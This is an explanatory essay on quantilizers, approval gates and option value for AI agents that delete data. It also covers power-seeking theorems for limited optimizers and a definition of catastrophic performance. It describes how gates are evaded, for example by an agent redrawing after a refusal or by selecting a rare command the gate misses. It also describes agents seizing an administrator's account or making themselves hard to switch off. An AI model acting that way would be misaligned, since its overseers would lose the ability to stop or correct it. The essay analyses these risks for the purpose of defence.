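An AI agent that maximizes an expected score can make the same mistake as the old cost-benefit calculations. Even if its objective is right on average, it will take the 10 and destroy the option unless its plan allows for what people may learn later.

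Irreversibility alone doesn't justify extra weight, though. If acting were worth 20, the option value would be zero, because even learning that the option was worth 16 wouldn't change the decision. Keeping a scratch file that nobody could ever want has no option value either.

Estimates of the size of option value vary widely. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes two. For forests in Costa Rica, option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at an Iowa lake, the cost they attached to committing immediately instead of learning more for a year was over 75% of their average willingness to pay. The forest result suggests that a designer should get a good estimate of the ordinary stakes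 before refining the option value.

### When waiting gains little

Waiting has value only if the decision maker learns something. If there is only a 50% chance that the information arrives, waiting is worth 11.5 in the example instead of 13. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone acted. An engineer may not be able to learn whether anybody needs an old storage volume until she takes it away. But she can disconnect it for a month and see who complains, which tells her almost as much as deleting it and lets her reconnect it if someone needs it.

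Delay can also gradually reduce an action's benefits or miss a window of opportunity, as the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes. If acting later is worth only 4 instead of 10, waiting is worth (16 + 4)/2 = 10, which is no better than acting now.

Doing nothing can also eliminate options. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where people may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but may also be unable to reverse the warming that happens while they wait. If waiting in the example above carries a chance *x* of losing both the 10 and the option, then waiting is worth 13(1 − *x*). This is less than the value of acting now once *x* exceeds 23%.

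If an agent must wait for a person's approval before every irreversible action, such as deleting old files, a disk might fill up and crash a database during the wait. Limiting the losses that the agent's actions can cause therefore doesn't limit all the losses of the company using it. The company also needs to know how long the agent can safely do nothing.

### A quantilizer followed by a gate

The ceiling for a quantilizer combined with a gate follows from simple arithmetic. In the storage example, the engineer takes an irreversible action in 5% of jobs, either deleting old volumes without a snapshot (D) or deleting the backup volume (E). Suppose a gate misses 5% of irreversible actions, independently of which action it is checking. If the engineer's own actions went through this gate, an irreversible one would get past it in 5% × 5% = 0.25% of jobs. Since a quantilizer makes no action more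 than 1/*q* times as likely, its chance per decision is at most

0.25%/*q*,

or 0.5% at *q* = 0.5.

A risk that may seem acceptable for one decision can become large over many. If each of 100 independent decisions has a 0.5% chance of letting an irreversible action through, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%. If the decisions aren't independent, the chance can be as high as 50%, the sum of the individual chances.

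| *q* | Irreversible actions the gate misses | Ceiling per decision | Ceiling over 100 independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5% | 0.25% | 22% |
| 0.5 | All (no gate) | 10% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2.5% | 92% |

Once *q* is 0.5, improving the gate reduces risk much more than making the search milder. Pure imitation would only halve the risk per decision, while cutting the gate's miss rate from 5% to 0.1% would divide it by 50. The company can also remove permission for some irreversible actions, which lowers the 5% in the base distribution.

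The company can't infer much about cost from a ceiling on probability unless it knows which actions the gate misses. If the gate misses D and E equally often, the expected hidden cost at *q* = 0.5 falls from $240 per job to $12. If all of its misses are deletions of the backup volume, the expected cost is $50, even though the probability of a miss is the same.

The arithmetic also assumes that the agent stops, or does something safe, when the gate refuses an action. At *q* = 0.05, the storage quantilizer draws only D and E, and the gate refuses 95% of these attempts. An agent that draws again after each refusal will eventually get one through in every job, so the calculated ceiling of 5% no longer holds.

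Limiting selection is just as important. Suppose the gate catches every irreversible action except one unusual command for deleting the backup volume, which engineers use once in 10,000 jobs. The gate would look excellent in a test, because it misses only 0.2% of the irreversible actions in ordinary work. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 uses the command at most once in 5,000 jobs, while a maximizer uses it every time, because the command saves the most money and the gate never stops it. An impact penalty doesn't help if its measure overlooks the same command, and a KL limit may still let a rare action become common.

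A bound therefore needs limited selection, a known miss rate and a limit on total risk across the whole sequence of decisions. If the company accepts a 1% chance of a missed irreversible action over 100 jobs, it can allow 0.01% per job. At *q* = 0.5, the gate may miss only one irreversible action in 1,000. To establish this with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the gate on about 3,000 irreversible actions and find no misses. Collecting that many examples would take about 60,000 ordinary jobs at the engineer's rate. Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer disagreed with about half of the reversibility labels he checked, so labels of that quality would be a poor basis for such a claim.

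With a gate that misses 5%, the same budget runs out after two jobs. A counter on irreversible actions doesn't solve this, because it can't count the ones the gate misses. The company has to limit how many decisions the agent makes before a person reviews its work and checks that everything important is still recoverable. An adjustable penalty like Overman and Bayati's can keep violations near a chosen rate, but it reacts after they happen.

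### Reversible steps that add up to a permanent loss

In the earlier example of customer records kept on three servers, only deleting the last copy is irreversible. A gate that always classes deleting a copy as reversible will allow all three deletions. A gate that checks whether another copy still exists will refuse the third, but it will have allowed the first two, so a single disk failure could then destroy the records.

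Often the final step looks no different from the rest. Suppose an agent makes 50 configuration changes, and an engineer has a 98% chance of reversing each one. Every change passes a gate that requires an 80% chance of reversal. But if she has to reverse all of them to recover the original configuration, and the chances are independent, she will succeed only 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36%, of the time. The chance drops below 80% at the twelfth change. A gate would stop the agent there only if it compared each new situation with a fixed checkpoint instead of with the situation one step earlier.

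Options can also expire without any action for a gate to check. Deleting duplicates after a snapshot (C) is reversible when the agent does it but becomes irreversible when the snapshot expires 30 days later. The company could treat the expiry as an action that needs approval.

Turner describes a much larger accumulation at the start of his dissertation. In his scenario, many small firms deploy AI systems that compete for people's attention and resources, until there are thousands of them and nobody can easily remove them. He considers the details implausibly specific, but the scenario still shows a limit of checking actions separately. If each firm could withdraw its own system at the time of deployment, a gate on each deployment would have approved them all.

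Even a complete restoration may come too late. If an agent archives a hospital's scans and retrieving them takes 12 hours, every file comes back, but a surgeon who needed one that morning has permanently lost the chance to use it. A gate should therefore compare how long restoration takes with how soon someone might need what is missing.

### When the gate's mistakes come together

The 39% figure assumes that the gate's mistakes are independent across decisions. Suppose instead that the gate has a 5% chance of being wrong about the company's storage system and missing every irreversible action in all 100 jobs, and that otherwise it misses none. At *q* = 0.5, the expected number of irreversible actions that get through is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one falls from 39% to 5%, and about ten get through if the gate fails.

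At the same error rate, correlated mistakes are better than independent ones for a company that can't survive even one loss, and worse for a company that could survive one loss but not ten. They are also much worse when safety depends on redundancy. Suppose an agent tries to delete all three copies of the customer records, and the gate has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing each deletion. If the mistakes are independent, the company loses every copy about once in 8,000 attempts. If a single misunderstanding causes all three mistakes, it loses every copy once in 20 attempts.

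For the same reason, a second gate may add little protection. Two gates that each miss 5% of irreversible actions together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent, but still miss 5% if both look up the same wrong label. A fault in a gate that many companies use could also hurt all of them at once. Staff who can recover one customer's data by hand may not be able to do it for thousands.

### Losses that nobody recognizes

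Designers can't know how often a gate misses losses until they define what counts as a loss. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time moves in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. Designers therefore have to choose which losses matter, and they can leave some out.

Suppose another 2% of the engineer's actions destroy something whose value nobody recognizes, such as the only record of an old experiment. The gate allows all of them. At *q* = 0.5, the agent may take such an action in up to 4% of its decisions, eight times the 0.5% from the gate's ordinary misses. Asking a person doesn't help if they don't recognize the loss either.

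Adding each loss to the list after someone discovers it helps with later cases, but the first loss may already be permanent. Marklund and colleagues similarly argue that designers can usually correct a reward once they identify a particular failure, but that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. The quantilizer's ceiling does cover unrecognized losses, but the company can't calculate that ceiling without knowing about the 2%.

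### Whose options the system preserves

The value of keeping options open depends on who will make the later decision. Attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own abilities, so it protects people's options only while the agent follows their corrections.

Preserving one party's options can also remove another's. Suppose a customer asks the storage company to erase her medical records permanently. If the agent keeps a hidden copy so that the deletion stays reversible, it preserves an option for the company and takes one away from the customer. A gate that follows only the reversibility score would block the permanent deletion she asked for.

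### Power-seeking by limited optimizers

An agent that keeps many options open for itself may do so at people's expense, for example by making itself hard to switch off. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* describes an agent as seeking power when it moves into situations from which it could do well on a wide range of goals. The paper proves that satisficers, quantilizers and best-of-*k* agents can have this tendency, as well as maximizers.

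Its simplest example comes from the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer stays alive under four of them. A satisficer that chooses at random among outcomes worth at least 3 certainly stays alive under two and has an even chance under the other four, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. A quantilizer with equal base probabilities and *q* = 2/3 has the same chances of survival as the satisficer.

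The general result is that if a larger set of outcomes contains *n* copies of a smaller set, at least *n* times as many rearrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. For example, if staying switched on leaves an agent with 500 times as many possible outcomes as switching off, and the outcomes have the right symmetry, at least 500 times as many rearrangements favour staying on.

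The theorem requires finitely many options, and each swap of outcomes that matches the small set with one of its copies must leave the full set of options unchanged. For quantilizers, every option must also have the same base probability. The theorem counts all rearrangements of the utilities equally, including goals that nobody would give an agent.

In the *Pac-Man* example, much of this tendency comes from the number of outcomes in which the agent stays alive. Averaged over the six orders, the maximizer, the satisficer and the quantilizer each stay alive two-thirds of the time, and so does an agent that ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random. The theorem therefore shows that weaker optimization doesn't remove the tendency, but not that quantilizers try hard to gain power.

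A base distribution of human behaviour can violate the condition of equal probabilities. If an engineer blocks her own replacement in one job in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 blocks its own replacement in at most two jobs in a million, however many outcomes doing so would make available. A satisficer that chooses among acceptable outcomes with equal probability has no such limit.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also lists cases where its results don't apply or aren't worrying. In one, the agent has the same interests as people. In another, changing the agent's goal doesn't change its choices in the way the results require. In a third, designers can redirect the agent's immediate actions but not its final outcomes.

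Capability affects how far designers can redirect an agent. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing its reward can't make it reach the options beyond that room. Algorithms that explore better can reach them. The paper speculates that more capable training methods will generally produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

This matters for gates because gaining power often looks reversible. If an agent gives itself another permission, an administrator can revoke it the next day. But if the agent also gains control of the administrator's account, she may no longer be able to revoke it. A designer should therefore require approval for any action that makes it harder for people to stop or correct the agent, even if the action would be easy to undo at the time.

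### Where to set the threshold for catastrophe

A company can accept some permanent losses, so it has to decide which ones need the tightest ceiling. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, measure how bad a result is on a scale between two reference values. The baseline value, *V*<sup>∅</sup>, is the expected value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, *V*<sup>⊥</sup>, is the expected value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

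*V* ≤ η*V*<sup>⊥</sup> + (1 − η)*V*<sup>∅</sup>,

where η runs from 0 to 1. At η = 0.5, an agent is catastrophic if it destroys at least half of the difference between the two values. A robot that breaks a vase falls below the baseline, but only slightly.

The numerical example is a grid with one square the designer wants to be near and another she wants to avoid. People have already brought the situation close to the good square and will keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the existing situation and 3.7 from expected improvements. A course of events unrelated to her wishes is worth 0. With η = 0.5, performance of 3.9 or less counts as catastrophic.

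Their more intuitive example is a player of *Minecraft*, a computer game about building with blocks, who has spent a long time building a city. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no city, so the orthogonal value represents the loss of nearly everything she built. The worst possible result would be even lower in value, such as a city full of giant spiders if she is terrified of them. Marklund and colleagues don't compare against this worst case because they are concerned with agents that ignore people's wishes, not agents that try to thwart them. They don't compare against the best possible result either, since an agent can fall far short of it and still do good.

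An earlier version of their definition used the outcome that a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would produce. They abandoned it because it is hard to know what such an agent would manage to do. The new definition requires the course of events to be independent of the designer's wishes and to have the shortest possible description in a programming language. They argue informally that this is catastrophic in *Minecraft* because a very short program cannot describe a good city, or a terrifying one. An invented programming language could give the best city the shortest description, but they consider such cases pathological.

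The definition averages over possible outcomes, weighted by the designer's beliefs before deployment, so an agent that risks a rare disaster may not count as catastrophic. Suppose an agent in the grid usually raises the value from 7.8 to 8.8, but has a 10% chance of reducing it to 0. Its average is 7.9, above the baseline, so it isn't catastrophic at any η. The definition also discounts later events. With the grid's discount factor of 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for 12% as much as an immediate one, so a permanent loss that begins then has little effect on the total.

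A designer could bound permanent losses by applying the same threshold to individual outcomes and limiting the probability of falling below it. Suppose the storage company's records are worth $1 million, and would be worthless if someone scrambled them. With η = 0.1, a loss of $100,000 or more is a catastrophe. Suppose also that the $10,000 hidden cost of deleting the backup volume comes from a 1% chance of losing all the records. The deletion costs the company an average of $9,100 after the saving, far less than $100,000, but judged by individual outcomes it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

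The company can then set a separate budget for catastrophes. With *q* = 0.5 and a gate that misses 5% of irreversible actions, an irreversible action gets through in at most 0.5% of decisions. Even if every one of these actions deletes the backup volume, a 1% chance of losing the records after a deletion keeps the chance of catastrophe to at most 0.005% per job, or 0.5% over 100 jobs. That is within a 1% budget, whereas a 1% budget for all irreversible actions would be used up after two jobs. However, the company may not know the chance of losing the records after a deletion until it needs the backup.
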